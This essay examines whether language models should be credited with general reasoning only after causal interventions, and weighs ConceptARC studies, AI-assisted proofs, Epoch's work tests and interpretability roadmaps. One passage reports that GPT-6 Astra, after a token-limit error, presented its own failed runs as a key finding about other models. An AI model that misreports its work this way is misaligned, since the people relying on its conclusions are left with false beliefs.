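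To evaluate a system, researchers test it on tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and then calculate what share of those adults the system outperforms. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and ideally be private so that the system cannot have seen the answers. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

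General reasoning, as this report uses the term, falls under two of the faculties. Reasoning covers deduction, induction, analogy and similar inferences, while problem solving includes *fluid reasoning*, the ability to find patterns and use them to solve new problems.

Burnell and colleagues' framework explicitly concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, a distinction they take from Marr. Yet they remark in their definition of reasoning that automatic pattern matching would typically not count, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality about mechanisms. Private tasks in varied formats can expose a crude pattern matcher, but a system that passed them all could still be a better pattern matcher. To resolve this, Burnell and colleagues would have to drop the remark, define pattern matching by the failures it causes, or accept some evidence about how the system works.

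They also advise against separating the model from its tools and other software, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and scores for the model alone would not represent the system people use. They recognise the drawback, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Their partial remedy is to give the people in the comparison the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but measuring how much the tools contributed would require removing them.

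*General Reasoning in LLMs*, a sequence of posts on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, addresses more directly whether language models can reason generally, especially in new domains. The question matters to its author because the answer affects how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The posts, from June 2024 to January 2025, present arguments on both sides and a first experiment on whether models can do scientific research in invented domains.

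According to the sequence's overview, a larger experiment found that models can do such research, though unreliably. The author considers it settled that no fundamental architectural limitation would stop language models from reaching AGI, and puts the probability that they will at 80 per cent if progress continues as expected. The overview doesn't mention ablation or internal mechanisms, which is reasonable for the author's purpose because a single genuine success is enough to refute the claim that such systems can never do a task.

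### The proposals compared

Neither kind of roadmap specifically requires the change-the-content test, in which researchers repeat an intervention on the same component with new content before they call a mechanism general. Burnell and colleagues ask for unfamiliar tasks but no interventions. The interpretability documents call for interventions, and several warn that findings may not generalise.

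| Proposal | Purpose | Evidence asked for | Role of ablation | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | Set priorities for interpretability | Hypotheses that predict behaviour, ideally with competitive practical use | One way to form and test hypotheses | A standard for general reasoning |
| Barez and colleagues | Evaluate claims about mechanisms | Results on five dimensions | Tests necessity, sufficiency and specificity | A separate dimension for new content |
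| Pragmatic interpretability | Make interpretability useful | Success on proxy tasks | Optional tool | Proof that the explanation is the right one |
| Joshi and colleagues | Match claims to evidence | Evidence at the level of the claim | Supports claims about interventions | A threshold for crediting an ability |
| Lin and Liu | Make causal claims open to criticism | Stated assumptions, with tests or possible refutations | Needs assumptions to support a causal claim | Purely behavioural claims |
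| Asiaee | Quantify uncertainty | Declared distributions and valid confidence ranges | One of the interventions whose effect it certifies | Whether the proposed mechanism is the right one |
| Burnell and colleagues | Measure progress towards AGI | Private tasks and human baselines | None | Mechanisms and the contribution of each part |
| *General Reasoning in LLMs* | Judge whether language models can reach AGI | Performance in new domains | None | Mechanisms |

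## Whether credit for general reasoning must wait for causal evidence

None of these roadmaps withholds credit for general reasoning until someone has intervened on a system's components. A case for doing so might run as follows:

1. Right answers can come from processes that fail on new problems.
2. Behaviour alone cannot tell those processes from general ones.
3. Interventions can.
4. So credit for general reasoning should wait for interventions.

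The last step depends on the other three and on a further assumption, that nobody should give credit for general reasoning until every rival explanation has been ruled out. That standard is demanding, and people rarely apply it to each other.

### Shortcuts behind right answers

The first premise has good support from a Santa Fe Institute study. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 ARC-style puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark, each based on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the final grid. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

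With the grids written as numbers and Python available, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. For a row with the codes 1, 3, 7, both rules give 3. For 3, 1, 7, the right answer is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 3.

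The comparison with people is imperfect. People saw pictures rather than numbers, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen only numbers. Beger and colleagues also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct answers. In addition, a model's stated rule may not be what produced its answer. The rule and the grid agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, which makes the rule a reasonable but not conclusive guide to the process.

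Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent, so it often found the rule but failed to apply it.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones have a related problem. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of the same kind, and tested each rule on ten grids. The best open model they tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. So the models probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles and something less reliable for many others, although errors in copying a grid would also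 lower the share of puzzles with all ten right.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides the best behavioural evidence on the other side. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős had raised in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs, if they are the corners of a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles. Let U(n) be the largest possible number of pairs. Erdős conjectured that

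U(n) ≤ n¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾

which means that the number of pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. The model disproved this. For some fixed c > 0, there are therefore arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n¹⁺ᶜ pairs. One mathematician, writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), calls the solution "an outstanding achievement".

In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent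 mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them from their training data, which would be the crudest alternative to reasoning. A model may still have combined familiar techniques in new ways until something worked, but a good deal of human mathematics is done that way too.

The length of a correct proof is also evidence. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, describes the argument that many failures are just a matter of reliability. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 15 dependent steps without a mistake only 46 per cent of the time, and 100 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. A long, correct argument therefore suggests either that the system's steps are very reliable or that something catches its mistakes.

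For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could catch mistakes and Alpöge was also involved, so the finished proof doesn't show how much the model, Lean and Alpöge each contributed. The unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do by itself. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model solved the problem in one shot, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejected the idea that it needed outside help such as Lean.

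### Success outside mathematics

General reasoning has to keep working in new domains, and even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a success in only one. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it made an elementary mistake when the research group Epoch AI gave it some of the group's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which the model set the token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Human researchers make mistakes like this too, but it is a mistake in reasoning rather than a gap in knowledge.

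In that round of tests, published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Hong (2026) repeated the tests in November with newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

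In another Epoch test, models tried to discover a new training method for AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the models' results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses the term "Jagged AGI" for this uneven profile, in which a model is often as good as an expert but well behind people in parts of many tasks. The description is fair, and it weakens the inference from ability in mathematics to ability in everything else.

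Whether the Epoch results count against general reasoning itself is less clear. Most people would also fail Epoch's standard without training, and nobody would conclude that they cannot reason. Some of the failures were not failures of reasoning. Fable 5.1, for instance, put too much information in a chart. The token-limit mistake is stronger evidence against general reasoning than the average scores are, because avoiding it required only a simple inference from the experiment's settings.

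### What answers alone can rule out

The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme version of the second premise in 1981. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Someone who saw only its replies could not tell it from a thinking person. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note that sceptics treat language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

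No real system could hold such a table, though, because covering every possible queue of just 20 people would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ entries. A system that does well on randomly chosen queues must use something more compact, and the plausible alternatives to general reasoning are shortcuts, each of which fails on some kind of problem. A tester who can guess how a shortcut would fail can write problems that expose it, but may otherwise miss it.

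Behavioural evidence has changed minds. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defined general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations, and at first treated models' near-total failure on disguised block puzzles as strong evidence that they lacked it. After OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on those puzzles, an added note said this should move readers significantly towards the view that language models can reason generally. Nobody had to look inside the model to learn this, although later work on QwQ-32B showed that disguised names can still hurt performance a lot.

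The second premise is true if "cannot" means that no finite set of answers proves that a process is general. But if it means that answers are poor evidence of whether a process is general, the premise is false, at least for tests that are new, varied and designed to detect particular shortcuts.

### Retrieval or reasoning

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine published a debate about what reasoning models are doing. The researchers it interviewed agreed that the models produce significant, accurate results, but disagreed about why they do and how much the reason matters.

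Bubeck thinks the model reasons as a person would, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. He dismissed *The Illusion of Thinking*, an earlier critique by Apple researchers in which models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. He attributed the collapse to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. On his account, the text a model writes before answering makes useful continuations more likely, whether or not it describes a line of thought, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. That would help explain why models have improved so steadily in coding and mathematics, where training can reward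 steps that resemble a solution and a check can reject results that don't work. He doesn't deny the models' achievements, and he says his hypothesis is not settled.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever anyone calls it. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the Santa Fe study, says how much the process matters depends on the use. Scientists rely on AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, without knowing which statistical associations it has learned. But she also says "you want the right answer for the right reason", so that you can trust the system even where no one can verify its answers.

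Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval is hard to test as it stands, because a process somewhere between retrieval and reasoning could produce almost any pattern of scores. He could make it more precise by predicting, for example, that success depends more on how many similar solutions a model has seen than on how many steps a problem needs. Epoch's results fit his account, but they also fit the view that models learn to reason best in areas where developers can easily grade their answers.

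Bubeck's comparison with people has a similar weakness. A correct proof does not show that a human-like process produced it, and the chain-of-thought experiments give a reason not to rely on a model's written account of its own process. Linzen's standard avoids both problems and is close to what general reasoning requires, as long as "reliably" includes reliability on new content.

### Why the mechanism might matter

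Perhaps credit should depend on the mechanism even if two systems give the same answers. Beckmann and Queloz provide a philosophical basis for this. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds in language models:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model uses one internal direction for many descriptions of the same thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it connects such directions into facts and keeps track of changes.
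- *Principled understanding*: it stops relying on separate memorised facts and uses a compact circuit that connects them.

The third kind is the closest to general reasoning. The first indication that training can produce such mechanisms is *grokking*, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The network typically becomes simpler inside when this happens, which is hard to explain if networks only collect surface statistics.

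For conceptual understanding, Beckmann and Queloz use an example from Anthropic's research on Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction in the model was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the direction is a causal lever that the model uses to produce its output. But activation that high is far outside the range of an ordinary run. As with the dormant pathways in GPT-2, the intervention shows that the direction can control the answer but is weaker evidence that it normally does.

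Because principled mechanisms coexist with crude heuristics in a model, Beckmann and Queloz ask which kind handles a given task instead of treating understanding as all or nothing. On this view, even ideal causal evidence about one circuit would not justify crediting the whole model with general reasoning.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a different reason to look beyond a list of successes. A system shows emergence ("more is different") when its many parts together have new properties that a few higher-level variables can describe, as temperature describes a gas without describing each molecule. The paper separates emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence ("less is more"), which uses capabilities more and more efficiently and quickly to solve problems. A student who learns one method for ordering people, parcels and dates is more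 intelligent in this sense than one who learns a separate method for each, even if they get the same marks.

If this is right, a model could keep acquiring abilities without becoming much more intelligent. But the distinction does not obviously favour ablation. Researchers can partly measure efficiency without examining a model's internals, by testing whether it needs fewer examples or less computation for a new kind of problem once it has learned related ones. And if a few higher-level variables best describe a model, removing one attention head at a time may be the wrong experiment. Swapping the values of the proposed variables, as in causal abstraction, would be a better test.

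### When interventions are ambiguous too

The experiments in earlier sections make the third premise look much weaker. A small drop in performance after ablation may mean that the component is irrelevant or that another has taken over its function, and a component that affects many tasks may be a general mechanism or a bottleneck.

Controls help with both problems, but researchers can still test an intervention on only a finite number of prompts, and can show that a mechanism is general only by trying it on new content. If behavioural tests cannot distinguish general processes from shortcuts because an untested problem might always expose a failure, then interventions can't either, because the mechanism might always behave differently on an untested problem. Under a more relaxed standard, both interventions and behaviour can provide good evidence. The argument for waiting for causal evidence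 works only if we hold behaviour to a stricter standard than interventions, and it gives no reason for the difference.

Interventions can still reveal things that ordinary scores miss. In Li and Webb's experiments, swapping the representation of a rule distinguished between models whose accuracy was almost the same.

But a well-chosen behavioural test, in which familiar tokens changed roles, also identified some of the models that had learned about tokens rather than patterns. Anyone who thought of that test could have identified them without an intervention, though the intervention would have been a useful warning to someone who hadn't.

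Internal evidence can also support general reasoning more strongly than behaviour does. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' representations of ARC-style puzzles cluster by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles' rules differ a lot. They conclude that the models form stable abstractions of these operations. Yet the same models rarely solved all ten grids of a puzzle. The clusters are only correlational evidence, so they do not show that the models use these abstractions. Even if the models do use them, they may not apply them reliably.

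The third premise is therefore true only in a limited form. A good intervention can distinguish a specified general process from a specified shortcut over a specified range of content.

### Objections to waiting

We credit students with reasoning based on what they say and do, without intervening on their brains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of outward evidence back to Descartes, who thought that the only reliable external sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Alan Turing later proposed judging machines by conversation too, though he didn't claim that passing his test would guarantee thought.

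The usual reply is that people have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so one ability is a good guide to others, which isn't true of language models. Freire and colleagues coin the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The reply is a good reason to give a model more tests, and stranger ones, than a student would get, but it doesn't explain why one of them must be an ablation. People aren't fully general reasoners either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in your head.

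Varied new tests may therefore be enough for many purposes, but test-writers will have to keep replacing the problems. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on its puzzles, which is one reason Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 others. They have now published those too. Test-writers may also never think of the variation that would expose a particular shortcut, and a supporter of waiting can fairly say that causal evidence would help most in such cases.

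A practical objection is that outsiders cannot ablate the components of closed models. If credit had to wait for such tests, independent researchers could not give it to the most capable systems, however well they performed. Companies could also avoid an unwelcome result by refusing access. Supporters of the requirement can answer that "unknown" is a legitimate verdict, and that companies could let auditors run the tests. That is a reasonable policy, but in the meantime results from small open models are a poor substitute, since the researchers in the Quanta debate accepted that negative findings about those models may not carry over to the latest products.

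### What the credit is for

How much evidence someone needs also depends on how they will use the verdict. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in her own work needs to know that the proof is correct, not how Claude helped to prove it. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that Lean checks the steps, but experts still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Neither task requires an ablation, or even a readable explanation. Alpöge's attempt to write such an explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

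When nobody will check a system's advice, however, the most useful evidence for trusting it is a low error rate on many similar, unseen tasks. Someone who had asked GPT-6 Astra to run that pilot experiment and read only its conclusions would have come away with a false belief about the models it tested. Causal evidence becomes more valuable when the question is unlike anything in the tests. Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios suggest this, since changing a single object in them could change the answer. But finding an abstract mechanism would not by itself show how often the system uses it.

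Causal evidence might be most useful for predicting future abilities, because current scores do not show whether a limit is temporary. But predictions based on claims about mechanisms can be badly wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that in 2024 François Chollet held that language models match patterns and cannot solve novel problems at any scale. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that. Chollet based his forecast on a general view of how these models work, not on a tested mechanism. A researcher who found that a model uses the same attention heads to order people and parcels could make a narrower forecast, such as that the model will also handle an invented relation like "more glorbish than", and test it the same afternoon.
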